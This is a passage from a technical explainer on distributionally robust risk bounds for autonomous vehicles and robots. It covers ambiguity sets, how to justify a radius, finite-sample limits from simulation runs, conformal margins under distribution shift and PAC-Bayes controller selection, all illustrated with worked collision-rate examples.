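If the loss is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, the worst-case expected loss is $\min(1, \kappa p)$, where $\kappa$ is the most by which any outcome's probability can be multiplied. The hypothetical vehicle collides in a hundredth of its runs. With $\kappa = 10$, the worst case is the average loss over the worst tenth of runs, which contains all the collisions, so it equals 0.01/0.1 = 0.10. In the detector training by Corso and colleagues, setting $\alpha = 0.8$ protects against any future becoming up to $1/(1 - 0.8) = 5$ times as probable.

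The correspondence extends beyond this example. In *A General Framework for Learning-Based Distributionally Robust MPC of Markov Jump Systems*, a study of systems that switch at random between modes, Schuurmans and Patrinos (2021) point out that every ambiguity set induces a coherent risk measure, a pessimistic average that obeys certain consistency rules, and that every coherent risk measure induces an ambiguity set. They add that the statistical interpretations differ. A designer who dislikes bad outcomes can choose $\beta$ = 0.1 as a matter of taste, but needs evidence that a new town's density ratio is at most 10 to claim that the result bounds the collision rate there.

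Sometimes the distribution of a model's inputs can shift while the distribution of outcomes for each input stays the same. *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts*, by Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, studies this case. For a vehicle, the input could be the street and the outcome could depend on random sensor noise. The worst case is then the conditional value at risk of the streets' average losses, rather than of the losses in individual runs.

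Allowing only the mix of streets to change can lower the bound considerably. If every street has a collision probability of 0.01, changing the mix cannot raise the risk, so the worst case is 0.01 at every $\kappa$, whereas the ordinary calculation gives 0.10 at $\kappa$ = 10. If instead 5% of streets have a collision probability of 0.2 and the rest have zero, the nominal rate is still 0.01. The worst case is then 0.10 at $\kappa$ = 10 but never exceeds 0.2, even at $\kappa$ = 50, where the ordinary calculation gives 0.5.

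Duchi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a regression in which 85% of the points lie in one noisy group. The worst subpopulation chosen by inputs and outcomes together consisted mostly of majority points that were far from the line by chance. The worst one chosen by inputs alone gave a close approximation to the true risk. Considering inputs alone has two drawbacks. Estimating a street's average loss directly requires several runs on the same street, which may be impractical outside a simulator. The bound also no longer applies if an unrecorded cause changes the outcomes for the same inputs. For example, if the new town has the same streets but dirtier sensors, the collision probability of each street changes.

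### Changing every run a little

A Wasserstein ball is suitable when all runs change slightly. It requires a distance $d(z, z')$ between runs. The Wasserstein distance between $P$ and $Q$ is then the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn $P$ into $Q$. Let $Z$ be the position of one parked car in metres. If cars in the new district stand 10 centimetres farther into the road than on the test course, the Wasserstein distance is at most 0.1 metres, even if no car stands exactly where one stood before.

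Suppose that the loss is Lipschitz with constant $L$, which means that it changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance between runs. Pair each test run $\hat Z$ with the run $Z$ to which its probability moves. Then

$$E_Q[\ell] - E_P[\ell] = E[\ell(Z) - \ell(\hat Z)] \le L\,E[d(Z, \hat Z)].$$

The left-hand side doesn't depend on the pairing, so we can choose the one with the smallest average distance, which is at most $\rho$. The worst-case risk is therefore at most the nominal risk plus $L\rho$. The term $L(K)\rho$ in the formula from Herceg and Antunes comes from this bound. Kuhn and colleagues report that the bound is exact for many linear prediction models. The bound is often loose for a loss that is steep in only a few places, because it applies the steepest slope to every run.

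As noted earlier, a 0-or-1 collision loss generally has no finite $L$, so the engineers need the full dual formula. Kuhn and colleagues prove that, for a positive radius and a loss that takes its higher value at every jump,

$$\sup_Q E_Q[\ell] = \inf_{\lambda \ge 0}\left\{\lambda\rho + E_P\!\left[\sup_z\{\ell(z) - \lambda\,d(z, \hat Z)\}\right]\right\}.$$

The inner supremum is the largest loss that any run can give after subtracting a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of distance from the test run $\hat Z$. For a collision loss, the worst case is either the test run itself or the nearest colliding run. If $D$ is the distance between these two runs, the supremum is $(1 - \lambda D)_+$. The condition on jumps only requires that contact count as a collision.

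Suppose that 1% of the invented vehicle's runs end in a collision. In another 2%, the vehicle would have collided if the parked car had stood half a metre from its actual position. In the remaining 97%, the car would have had to stand 2 metres away. A radius of 0.1 metres allows the car's position to change by an average of 0.1 metres across all runs. The worst case comes from moving the car first in the runs that need the least movement to produce a collision. Moving it half a metre in 2% of the runs uses 0.01 metres of the average, and the remaining 0.09 metres is enough to move it 2 metres in another 4.5%. The worst-case collision probability is therefore 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.045 = 0.075.

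The dual gives the same answer at $\lambda$ = 0.5, because 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.75 = 0.075. The expression $(1 - \lambda D)_+$ has the same shape as the sloped loss described earlier, with $D$ in place of the gap and $1/\lambda$ in place of the margin $m$, so minimising over $\lambda$ means choosing the margin with the lowest bound. At a radius of 0.1 metres, a margin of 2 metres is best. At a radius of 0.005 metres, a margin of 0.5 metres gives a bound of 0.02, while a margin of 2 metres gives 0.0275.

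Finding $D$ is the hard part. Engineers have to search a simulator for the smallest change to each test run that causes a crash. A search that misses a nearby crash overestimates $D$, which makes the bound too low. An underestimate only makes the bound looser, so a proved lower limit on $D$ is enough.

Physical knowledge sometimes gives a limit on how far each run can move, rather than on the average movement. The infinite-order Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$ contains the distributions reachable by moving every run by at most $\rho$. For a collision loss, the worst-case risk over this ball is the share of test runs within $\rho$ of a collision. In the example, the worst case is 0.03 when each run can move at most half a metre, but 0.275 when only the average movement is limited to half a metre, because a few runs can then move much farther.

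Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, argue that the worst distributions in Wasserstein balls are also more realistic. In a numerical test with uncertain demand, they compared a Wasserstein ball with one based on Burg entropy (the Kullback-Leibler divergence with its direction reversed). The Burg worst case concentrated on disconnected ranges of demand, whereas the Wasserstein worst case had the shape they expected. This is a judgement of plausibility in one problem, and it carries over to a vehicle only if the distance between runs reflects similarity that matters for driving. Pixel-by-pixel distance between images often doesn't, since shifting the whole image by one pixel can change more pixel values than adding a distant pedestrian. A distance based on obstacle positions, sun angle and rainfall is usually safer.

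Total variation is the special case in which any two different runs are a distance of 1 apart, so the average distance moved is the share of runs that change. A collision loss then has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the nominal risk plus $L\rho$ is again $p + \rho$. The difficulty with a 0-or-1 loss therefore comes from combining its jump with a distance that is small between similar runs.

### Moments, marginals and independence

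A moment set contains every distribution whose mean and variance equal given values or lie in given ranges. Suppose the error in the estimated distance to an obstacle has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. By Chebyshev's inequality, an error of half a metre or more, which is 5 standard deviations, has probability at most 1/25, or 0.04. Kuhn and colleagues give the distribution that attains this bound. It puts probability 0.96 on an error of 0 and 0.02 on an error of half a metre in each direction.

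No real sensor behaves like that, and a normal distribution with the same mean and variance would give a probability of less than one in a million. Intermediate assumptions can lower the limit. For example, if the errors also have a single peak at 0, Gauss's inequality lowers it from 0.04 to 0.018. A moment set includes errors far larger than any in the tests, if they are rare enough to leave the variance unchanged. It excludes a change in the moments themselves, such as a constant bias in fog, unless it includes a range of means. Mean and variance are popular in planning because a planner can convert them into a constraint on its path.

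Marginal sets suit components that have been tested separately. A camera might miss an obstacle with probability 0.10 and a radar with probability 0.05, but nobody has measured how often both miss it. The probability of a joint miss is at most 0.05, which occurs if the camera misses everything that the radar misses. Kuhn and colleagues trace such bounds to George Boole's work in 1854 and Maurice Fréchet's explicit inequalities of 1935. The same reasoning applies to successive frames from one camera, where the dependence between misses is unknown.

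If the two sensors fail independently, the joint probability is only 0.005. Independence is a strong assumption, because fog can affect both. A weaker assumption is conditional independence, where the sensors fail independently once the weather is fixed. Suppose fog is present in 10% of runs. The camera misses an obstacle with probability 0.55 in fog and 0.05 otherwise, and the radar with probability 0.32 in fog and 0.02 otherwise. The overall miss rates are still 0.10 and 0.05, but the joint rate is 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.32 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0185. This is nearly four times the figure under full independence and well below the limit of 0.05. A set built on this assumption excludes any common cause other than the weather, such as a wet leaf that covers both sensors.

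Independence also complicates the computation, because standard optimisation methods rely on the set of distributions being convex, meaning that it contains all mixtures of its members. In the example, the sensors fail independently in fog and in clear weather but not in a mixture of the two, so a set of independent distributions isn't convex.

Engineers often have several kinds of knowledge about the distribution in use. If that distribution belongs to each of several sets, the smallest of their worst cases is a valid bound. The worst case over the distributions common to all the sets can be lower still but is harder to compute. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) develops tractable approximations for sets that combine Wasserstein, divergence and moment information.

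### Why radii are not comparable

The same number means different things in different distances. Even the order of the worst cases changes with the nominal collision probability.

| Ambiguity set | Radius | Worst case if $p$ = 0.01 | Worst case if $p$ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.05 | 0.060 | 0.050 |
| Kullback-Leibler | 0.1 | 0.081 | 0.023 |
| Chi-squared | 0.1 | 0.041 | 0.0033 |
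| Density ratio | at most 10 | 0.10 | 0.001 |

The density ratio gives the highest bound for the first vehicle and the lowest for the second. Under total variation, making the vehicle a hundred times safer on the test course barely lowers the bound, because nearly all of the bound comes from the 5% of runs that are left unrestricted. Under a density ratio, the bound falls by the same factor as the nominal rate. The Kullback-Leibler worst case is 8 times the nominal rate for the first vehicle and over 200 times for the second.

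Inequalities connect some of these distances, but using them to convert a radius can loosen the bound. By Pinsker's inequality, a Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.1 lies inside a total variation ball of radius $\sqrt{0.1/2}$, or about 0.224. The total variation ball gives a bound of 0.234, while using the Kullback-Leibler ball directly gives 0.081. A Wasserstein radius has units, such as metres, so comparing it with the others requires knowing how far the test runs are from a collision.

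Fixing one shift and measuring it in each distance is more informative. Suppose it rained in 10% of test runs and will rain in 30% of runs in use, and rainy runs and dry runs are otherwise unchanged. The total variation distance is 0.2, which gives the invented vehicle a bound of 0.21. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0.154, which gives 0.10. The chi-squared divergence is 0.444, which gives 0.076. The largest density ratio is 3, which gives 0.03. All four bounds are correct, but the density ratio describes this shift best, and its bound is exact if every collision happened in the rain. The choice of distance alone can therefore make the bound seven times as high.

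### Where a radius can come from

The rain example suggests one justification, based on the mix of conditions in the tests. If a tenth of the test runs were rainy, even a district with constant rain has a density ratio of 10 with respect to the weather. If only 2% were rainy, the ratio would be 50 and the invented vehicle's bound would rise to 0.5. Testing more often in rare conditions therefore reduces the radius needed later, although it also changes the nominal collision rate. The argument assumes that rainy runs in the new district resemble those on the test course, and the engineers have to defend that assumption separately.

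The company can also use past sites to choose the radius. Suppose it has worked in eight districts and measured how far each differs from the test course. It can take the largest of the eight distances as the radius. If the new district and the eight past ones are all equally likely to be the farthest from the course, the radius is too small with probability at most 1/9. The company would need 19 past districts to reduce this bound to 1/20. The calculation fails if the company is expanding from easy districts into difficult ones.

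Measuring those distances is difficult when $Z$ is complicated. Kuhn and colleagues note that computing the second-order Wasserstein distance, which averages squared distances, can be intractable even if one of the two distributions has only two possible values. In practice the engineers would compare a few recorded features, such as weather, traffic density and obstacle positions, so the resulting set would cover only changes in those features.

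Physical limits can justify a Wasserstein radius without data from past sites. If a bracket holds a sensor to within 2 centimetres of its intended position, that tolerance applies to every run, so the infinite-order ball is appropriate. A legal speed limit or the highest possible sun angle can be used in the same way. Each of these limits is convincing for the quantity it concerns, but none of them restricts how pedestrians behave.

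The most direct evidence for choosing the family is a sample from the place of use. Schuurmans and Patrinos use such data in a controller for a system that switches between a finite number of modes with unknown probabilities. The controller counts the switches as it operates, estimates their probabilities, and surrounds the estimates with ambiguity sets that contain the true probabilities with high probability. It updates the sets as data arrive. Schuurmans and Patrinos prove that, under their assumptions, the controller keeps the system within its constraints while acting less cautiously than one designed for every possible switch. They also point out that no useful ambiguity set can contain the true distribution with certainty.

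The proof assumes that the switching probabilities stay constant and that the system keeps returning to every mode. A district that changes with the seasons violates the first assumption. For a vehicle, the samples don't have to include crashes. A human driver can record the streets before the automated vehicle arrives, but the recording is less useful if $Z$ describes the detector's images, because of closed-loop distribution shift.

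A radius may have to cover both sampling error and a real shift. *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (Azizian et al., 2023) shows how large a shift a Wasserstein ball around the recorded data can cover after allowing for sampling error. For smooth losses and under further conditions, if sampling error accounts for $\rho_n$, a ball of radius $\rho$ covers real shifts of up to $\sqrt{\rho(\rho - \rho_n)}$ with high probability. With $\rho$ = 0.10 and $\rho_n$ = 0.02, the ball covers shifts of up to about 0.089. The paper also identifies a critical radius beyond which the worst case can stop depending on the data.

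### When the radius is a matter of convenience

Critics can object that much of this justification is missing in practice, and that people choose a radius because it gives a workable answer. The literature on training models offers some support for this objection, since Zhou and Liu treat the radius as a hyperparameter that the user adjusts, and Duchi and colleagues assume a minimum size for the subpopulation rather than estimating it. This is reasonable in training, because one can test the model on new data and change the setting if it performs badly. A safety bound, however, has to hold before anybody has such data. If engineers lower the radius until the bound meets a target, the bound is still correct for the smaller set, but they have no reason to believe that the new district belongs to it.

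Engineers can avoid choosing a radius in advance by reversing the calculation and reporting the largest radius at which the requirement still holds. Suppose the hypothetical vehicle's collision probability per run must not exceed 0.05. The largest radius is then 0.04 in total variation, 0.041 in Kullback-Leibler divergence, and 0.16 in chi-squared divergence, and the largest density ratio is 5. The engineers can say that the vehicle meets the requirement if either at most 4% of runs change or no kind of run becomes more than five times as frequent.

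People who know the district can assess statements like these. If it rained in 10% of the test runs, the vehicle still meets the requirement in a district where it rains half the time, provided that rainy and dry runs there are like those on the course. The reply is good because it separates a calculation about the vehicle from a judgement about the place, so different people can check each. Someone still has to make that judgement, and a large tolerance can mislead them. The chi-squared figure of 0.16 and the total variation figure of 0.04 come from the same vehicle and the same requirement, although the first looks like a tolerance four times larger. And a tolerance of 5 in the density ratio doesn't cover a district with trams if the test course had none.

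## Accounting for limited data

The worst cases calculated so far treat the measured collision rate of 0.01 as exact. The engineers measured it over a small number of runs, so they need to allow for error in it as well as for the change of conditions.

### An upper limit from 400 runs

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, bound a robot's failure probability with an exact binomial limit. For the invented vehicle, it is the largest collision rate $q$ at which four or fewer collisions in 400 runs would still have a probability of at least $\delta$:

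$$\bar q = \max\{q : \Pr[\mathrm{Bin}(400, q) \le 4] \ge \delta\}.$$

With $\delta$ = 0.05, the limit is 0.0227, so the engineers can say with 95% confidence that the nominal rate is no higher than that. If they repeated the set of 400 runs many times and computed a new limit each time, the limit would fall below the true nominal rate at most 5% of the time.

Hoeffding's inequality is a common alternative that works for any loss between 0 and 1. It adds $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ to the measured average, where $n$ is the number of runs. That term is 0.061 here, so the limit is 0.071, about three times the exact one. The inequality is loose because it allows for the largest possible variance, 0.25, while the collision loss has a variance of only 0.0099. The empirical Bernstein inequality uses the measured variance and gives a limit of 0.045. There is no reason to use either inequality for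 a 0-or-1 loss, because the exact limit is available.

The exact limit doesn't apply to a graded loss, so Vincent and colleagues take the share $\epsilon = \sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ of runs with the lowest losses and replace those losses with the highest possible one. This gives the worst case over a total variation ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the recorded runs. For the vehicle that always passes obstacles at 1 metre and has a sloped loss of 0.5 in every run, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 0.561, whereas replacing 6.1% of the losses with 1 gives 0.531.

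None of these limits depends on how complicated the vehicle or its detector is, because each run contributes a single number. But the runs must be independent draws from the nominal distribution. The 400 runs contain 20,000 frames, but counting frames as separate samples would make the limit far too low, since misses tend to come in streaks. Whole runs can depend on one another too. If the engineers drove all 400 on two days, the data contain little information about how the collision rate varies with the weather.

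### Adding the shift once

Adding a total variation radius of 0.05 to the 95% limit of 0.0227 gives a bound of about 0.073 on the collision rate in use. Using Hoeffding's limit instead would give 0.121.

The same two steps work for the other ambiguity sets. A higher nominal rate never lowers the worst case, so the engineers can use the upper limit in the formula instead of the measured rate.

| Ambiguity set | Radius | Worst case from the measured rate, 0.01 | Worst case from the upper limit, 0.0227 |
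|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.05 | 0.060 | 0.073 |
| Kullback-Leibler | 0.1 | 0.081 | 0.116 |
| Chi-squared | 0.1 | 0.041 | 0.070 |
| Density ratio | at most 10 | 0.10 | 0.227 |

The total variation bound adds the shift to the sampling error, while the density-ratio bound multiplies the sampling error by ten, so more test runs tighten the density-ratio bound much more. With 40 collisions in 4,000 runs, the upper limit would be 0.013. The total variation bound would fall only from 0.073 to 0.063, while the density-ratio bound would fall from 0.227 to 0.13.

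Engineers can easily count an allowance twice or leave one out. A total variation ball of radius 0.05 around the recorded runs gives a risk bound of 0.06, which ignores sampling error. They could correct this by enlarging the radius by Hoeffding's 0.061, which raises the bound to 0.121. If they also replaced the measured 0.01 with the upper limit of 0.0227, they would count the sampling error twice and get 0.134. They can avoid these mistakes by first deciding where to centre the ball, because the radius covers only the shift when the centre is the nominal distribution but must also cover sampling error when the centre is the data.

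The probabilities of error also add up. The radius taken from eight past districts was too small with probability at most 1/9, so combining it with a 95% upper limit on the nominal rate gives a bound that can fail with probability up to 0.16. If the engineers can instead justify a radius of 0.05 with 97.5% confidence, they can use a 97.5% upper limit on the nominal rate, which is 0.0254, and the resulting bound of 0.075 holds with 95% confidence overall.

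Vincent and colleagues tested the additive version on a simulated four-legged robot. They changed the spread of its starting states after building the bound, and compared allowances of 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 for the increase in failure probability. Whenever the actual increase was within the allowance, the bound held at least as often as guaranteed. They note that choosing the allowance may be difficult, since the simulator alone can't be used to measure how far it is from reality.

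### Balls centred on the data

Much of the literature draws a Wasserstein ball around the recorded data and makes it large enough to contain the nominal distribution. Wu, Ning and Shi (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Control with End-to-End Statistically Guaranteed Metric Learning*, use such a ball for linear systems with random disturbances. If extreme disturbances are rare enough, a ball of radius $r \le 1$ around $n$ independent samples contains the true distribution with probability at least

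$$1 - c_1 \exp\!\left(-c_2\, n\, r^{\max(d,2)}\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates in each sample, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. To keep this probability fixed as $n$ grows, the radius has to shrink in proportion to $n^{-1/\max(d,2)}$.

The slow rate comes from the geometry of high-dimensional space. Suppose the true distribution is spread evenly over a $d$-dimensional unit cube. Turning the data into that distribution requires moving probability from the sample points to every part of the cube. A ball of radius $r$ has a volume proportional to $r^d$, so $n$ such balls cover most of the cube only if $r$ is roughly $n^{-1/d}$ or larger. Most of the cube is therefore at least about that far from every sample. In 10 dimensions, halving this distance takes 1,024 times as much data.

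Control problems quickly become high-dimensional because each sample is a whole run. In Wu and colleagues, for example, each sample is a complete disturbance sequence. If two numbers describe the disturbance at each of 50 steps, a sample has 100 coordinates, and halving the radius takes about $10^{30}$ times as many runs. The constants in the formula also depend on the unknown distribution, so the formula shows how the radius shrinks with more data, but engineers can't use it to calculate the radius itself.

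Wu and colleagues reshape the ball so that it extends farther in some directions than in others, learning the shape from the controller's performance. To preserve the guarantee, they multiply the radius by the largest factor by which the new distance stretches the old one, so that the reshaped ball contains the original. Reshaping the ball can lead to a better controller, which is their aim, but it cannot lower the worst-case risk of a controller that is already fixed.

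### When the dimension stops mattering

A ball can give a valid bound without containing the nominal distribution, as long as the worst-case risk over the ball is at least the nominal risk for the losses that the engineers care about. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) points out that this condition is weaker than containing the true distribution, and that the smallest radius that meets it often shrinks much faster as the sample grows.

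The sloped collision loss changes by at most $L$ = 0.5 per metre, so a radius of $\rho$ metres adds at most $0.5\rho$ to the measured average. By Hoeffding's inequality, adding 0.061 is enough for 400 runs at 95% confidence. A radius of 0.122 metres adds this much, whether a run has 2 coordinates or 2,000. For one fixed controller, though, this is only a roundabout way to apply Hoeffding's inequality.

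The stronger theorems cover many losses at once, and so apply to a controller that engineers choose after looking at the data. Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proves such a result for general classes of losses. Write $P_n$ for the distribution that gives each recorded run a probability of $1/n$, and let $\theta$ index the possible decisions. Under suitable conditions, with high probability and for every $\theta$ simultaneously,

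$$E_P[\ell_\theta] \le \sup_{Q:\, W(Q, P_n) \le \rho_n} E_Q[\ell_\theta] + \epsilon_n.$$

Apart from logarithmic factors, $\rho_n$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ and the remainder $\epsilon_n$ as $1/n$. Earlier researchers had reached the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate only for special losses, such as those of linear regression, or in the limit of infinite data. According to Gao, the constants depend only mildly on the dimension in various applications.

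Gao's conditions restrict both the losses and the data-generating distribution. The losses must have a bounded slope or a slope that changes smoothly, which excludes the 0-or-1 collision loss. *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions* (2024) also obtains finite-sample results that avoid the curse of dimensionality, but without assuming the inequalities that Gao requires of the data-generating distribution.

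The smaller $1/\sqrt{n}$ radius also changes how engineers can account for a distribution shift of size $s$. If the ball of radius $\rho_n$ contains the nominal distribution, then by the triangle inequality, the ball of radius $\rho_n + s$ with the same center contains every distribution within distance $s$ of the nominal one. This argument fails for the $1/\sqrt{n}$ radius, because that ball need not contain the nominal distribution. If the loss has slope at most $L$, engineers can instead bound the nominal risk and then add $Ls$.

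### Conformal prediction under a shift

Engineers sometimes need a margin around a prediction rather than a limit on a collision rate. Conformal prediction uses ranked errors from calibration data to set a margin that a new error exceeds with at most a chosen probability $\delta$. Suppose the engineers have the largest prediction error from each of $K$ = 400 runs and choose $\delta$ = 0.1. The margin is then the 361st smallest of these errors. If a new run comes from the same distribution, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking, so it falls within the margin with a probability of at least 361/401, which is just over 0.90.

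If conditions change, a new error may exceed this margin more often. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, correct for the change when an f-divergence limits it. These divergences are the averaged penalties on the density ratio described earlier, and they include Kullback-Leibler, chi-squared and total variation. The correction has four steps:

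1. Let $g(\beta)$ be the smallest probability that any distribution in the ball gives to an event whose nominal probability is $\beta$. For a total variation ball of radius $\epsilon$, $g(\beta) = \max(0, \beta - \epsilon)$.
2. Find the largest nominal coverage $\beta$ with $g(\beta) \le 1 - \delta$. With $\epsilon$ = 0.05 and $\delta$ = 0.1, it is 0.95, so a margin with 95% coverage in the old conditions has at least 90% in the new ones.
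3. Multiply that coverage by $1 + 1/K$ to allow for the finite calibration set.
4. Multiply by $K$, round up, and take the calibration error with that rank. Here the calculation is 401 × 0.95 = 380.95, so the margin is the 381st smallest error instead of the 361st.

A Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.1 requires a nominal coverage of about 0.983, which makes the margin the 395th smallest error. With total variation, no finite margin exists once $\epsilon$ reaches $\delta$, however much calibration data there is, because all the shifted probability could go to runs with enormous errors. The Kullback-Leibler ball doesn't have this cut-off, since it excludes runs that are impossible under the nominal distribution.

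Processing two random quantities in the same way cannot increase an f-divergence between their distributions. A limit on the shift in whole runs therefore also limits the shift in their errors. Each run's error is a single number, so the number of coordinates in a run doesn't affect the calculation.

Zhao and colleagues use the margin to monitor a system while it operates. They write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time such as "the altitude always stays above 60 feet". Each run gets a score that is positive if the run meets the requirement and larger if it meets it comfortably. Partway through a run, a neural network predicts the remaining states, and the monitor calculates the predicted score. The calibration error is the predicted score minus the true one, so subtracting the margin from a new prediction gives a lower limit on the true score.

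The first experiment used one simulated F-16 flight with independent noise added at each time step. The noise had a standard deviation of 3 feet in the calibration data and 3.5 feet in the test data. The experiment used $\delta$ = 0.2 and $\epsilon$ = 0.142, and was repeated 50 times with 2,000 calibration flights and 100 test flights. With the first method, only the corrected margin achieved the intended 80% coverage. A second method, which predicts each part of the requirement separately so that a violation is easier to explain, reached 80% even without the correction because it was already more conservative.

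In the second experiment, a simulated robot arm carried a box past a human inspector and had to move slowly near them. Calibration runs started with the box at a random point in a 20-centimetre square, and test runs used the same square moved by 1 centimetre in each direction. With 1,500 calibration runs, $\delta$ = 0.2 and $\epsilon$ = 0.076, the more explainable method achieved more than 80% coverage.

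Both experiments depended on measuring the shift in the errors rather than in the whole runs. For the box, the two squares of starting positions overlap by about 90%, so the starting positions alone differ by a total variation distance of nearly 0.10. The estimates for the errors were 0.051 and 0.076. For the aircraft, the two noise levels act over about 100 independent time steps, so the total variation distance between whole flights is more than 0.4. This exceeds $\delta$, so a radius for whole flights would have given an infinite margin.

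The smaller radius is harder to justify in advance, because it depends on the predictor and the requirement as well as the environment. Zhao and colleagues estimated it from hundreds of runs under the shifted conditions. Engineers with that many runs from those conditions could calibrate on them directly and avoid the correction. The experiments therefore show that the margin works when the radius is about right, but not how to find the radius without data from the shifted conditions.

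The guarantee is also weaker than a monitor's user might expect, because it bounds the error rate over all runs, not over approved runs. At most 20% of all runs have a true score below the limit. If the monitor approves only half of the runs, all of those errors could be among the approved runs, and up to 40% of those could fail.

### Margins from a Wasserstein ball

In *Risk-controlling Prediction with Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Iutzeler and Mazoyer (2025) widen the margin until the worst-case risk over a Wasserstein ball around the calibration data is no higher than a target. The risk is the probability that the outcome falls outside the margin. The ball uses the second-order Wasserstein distance, so moving a point twice as far counts four times as much.

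Suppose that 5% of calibration errors exceed a margin of 1 metre, 10% are 0.8 metres and the rest are 0.2 metres. For simplicity, let the outcomes change but not the inputs. With a radius of 0.05 metres, the average squared movement can be at most 0.0025. Moving an error from 0.8 metres to the margin is a squared movement of 0.04, so at most another 0.0025/0.04 = 6.25% of the outcomes can reach the margin. The worst-case risk is therefore 0.05 + 0.0625 = 0.1125. Widening the margin to 1.03 metres reduces it to about 0.097, which meets a target of 0.10.

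Ordinary conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over calibration sets. In the example with 400 errors, the true coverage of the 361st smallest error varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, so it falls below 90% for roughly half of them. Iutzeler and Mazoyer instead require the risk to meet the target for at least a share $1 - \delta$ of calibration sets. Their theorem splits the radius into a part for sampling error and a part for the shift. It also holds for all margins and predictors at once, so engineers can train the predictor and choose its margin with the same data.

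The weakness is the sampling part of the radius, which shrinks only as $n^{-1/d}$ because the theorem requires the ball to contain the nominal distribution. Its constants are also unknown. Iutzeler and Mazoyer say that the proofs of the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate don't apply to their loss because it is discontinuous. They still used a radius proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the experiments because it performed well.

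One experiment tested a rule that sets the Wasserstein radius by adding a part for sampling error to a part for distribution shift. It used synthetic regression data with five inputs, 250 calibration points and a target risk of 0.1. Over 100 repetitions, the Wasserstein margins were narrower than those from Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities and still gave acceptable coverage. Adding noise to the inputs then shifted the data by a Wasserstein distance of 0.612. With the sampling part set at 0.894, the rule gave a radius of about 1.51. A radius of 0.5 was too small even without the shift, a radius of 1 worked only without it, and a radius of 2 worked in both cases. The margins from Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities also withstood the shift, but only because they were so wide. The experiment supports adding the two parts, but the resulting bound isn't proven unless the constant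 used to set the radius is.

Iutzeler and Mazoyer describe work by Aolaritei and colleagues as complementary to theirs. That work uses the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, which allows every run to move a little and a small share of runs to move anywhere. If the small movements change each error by at most 10 centimetres and the share is 5%, the margin is the 381st smallest of 400 errors plus 10 centimetres.

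| Method | Shift covered | Effect on the margin | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | A limited share of runs changes in any way | Higher rank | Infinite margin once $\epsilon \ge \delta$ |
| Kullback-Leibler | Familiar runs change in frequency | Higher rank | No protection against new kinds of run |
| Wasserstein | Runs move a limited distance on average | Widened until the worst-case risk meets the target | Unknown constants in the sampling part of the radius |
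| Lévy–Prokhorov | Every run moves a little and a few move anywhere | Higher rank plus a fixed distance | Two allowances to justify |

Total variation is the most practical choice for an engineer who can justify a limit on the share of changed runs, because every number in the calculation is known. The Wasserstein method is more attractive when every run changes slightly, but the engineer must accept an unproven radius.

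### Choosing a controller with the same data

The binomial limit assumes that the engineers chose the controller before the test. Suppose they instead test ten planners with 400 runs each and keep the one with the lowest limit. That planner may just have been lucky. If all ten are equally good, the lowest limit is valid only if all ten are, and the probability of that can be as low as $0.95^{10}$, or about 0.60. Vincent and colleagues correct for $m$ candidates by using an error probability of $1 - (1-\delta)^{1/m}$ for each. For ten planners this is 0.0051, and the limit for a chosen planner with four collisions rises from 0.023 to 0.031.

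This correction doesn't work for a controller with continuously adjustable settings, because the number of candidates is infinite. PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) theory covers that case. Before seeing the data, the engineers choose a probability distribution over controllers, called the prior $\pi_0$. After seeing the data, they choose a second distribution, called the posterior $\pi$, and draw the controller from it at random. The further $\pi$ is from $\pi_0$, the looser the bound.

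Herceg and Antunes add a distribution shift to this theory. Let $R_\rho(K)$ be the worst-case expected loss of controller $K$ over a first-order Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$ around the nominal distribution, and let $\hat R(K)$ be its average loss on $n$ independent recorded samples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every posterior $\pi$ simultaneously,

$$E_\pi[R_\rho(K)] \le E_\pi\!\left[\hat R(K) + L(K)\rho\right] + \sqrt{\frac{2\,E_\pi[\sigma(K)^2]\left(\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) + \ln(n/\delta)\right)}{n-1}}.$$

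The empirical loss $\hat R(K)$ and the shift penalty $L(K)\rho$ were described earlier, and $L(K)$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss. The square root is the complexity term, which contains the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior and a number $\sigma(K)$ that limits how widely the loss varies. The loss must be sub-Gaussian, meaning that large deviations from its mean are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma(K)$.

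The proof uses the Lipschitz bound for Wasserstein balls to obtain the penalty, and an existing PAC-Bayes theorem to bound the nominal risk by the average loss on the data plus the complexity term. Because the ball is centred on the nominal distribution, $\rho$ covers only the shift and the complexity term covers only the sampling error, so the $n^{-1/d}$ rate does not appear in the bound.

For a loss between 0 and 1, $\sigma(K)$ is at most 0.5. With 400 runs and $\delta$ = 0.05, the complexity term is 0.106 if the posterior equals the prior, and 0.154 if their divergence is 10. The corresponding term in Hoeffding's inequality, for one controller chosen in advance, is 0.061. With 40,000 runs and a divergence of 10, the complexity term falls to 0.017.

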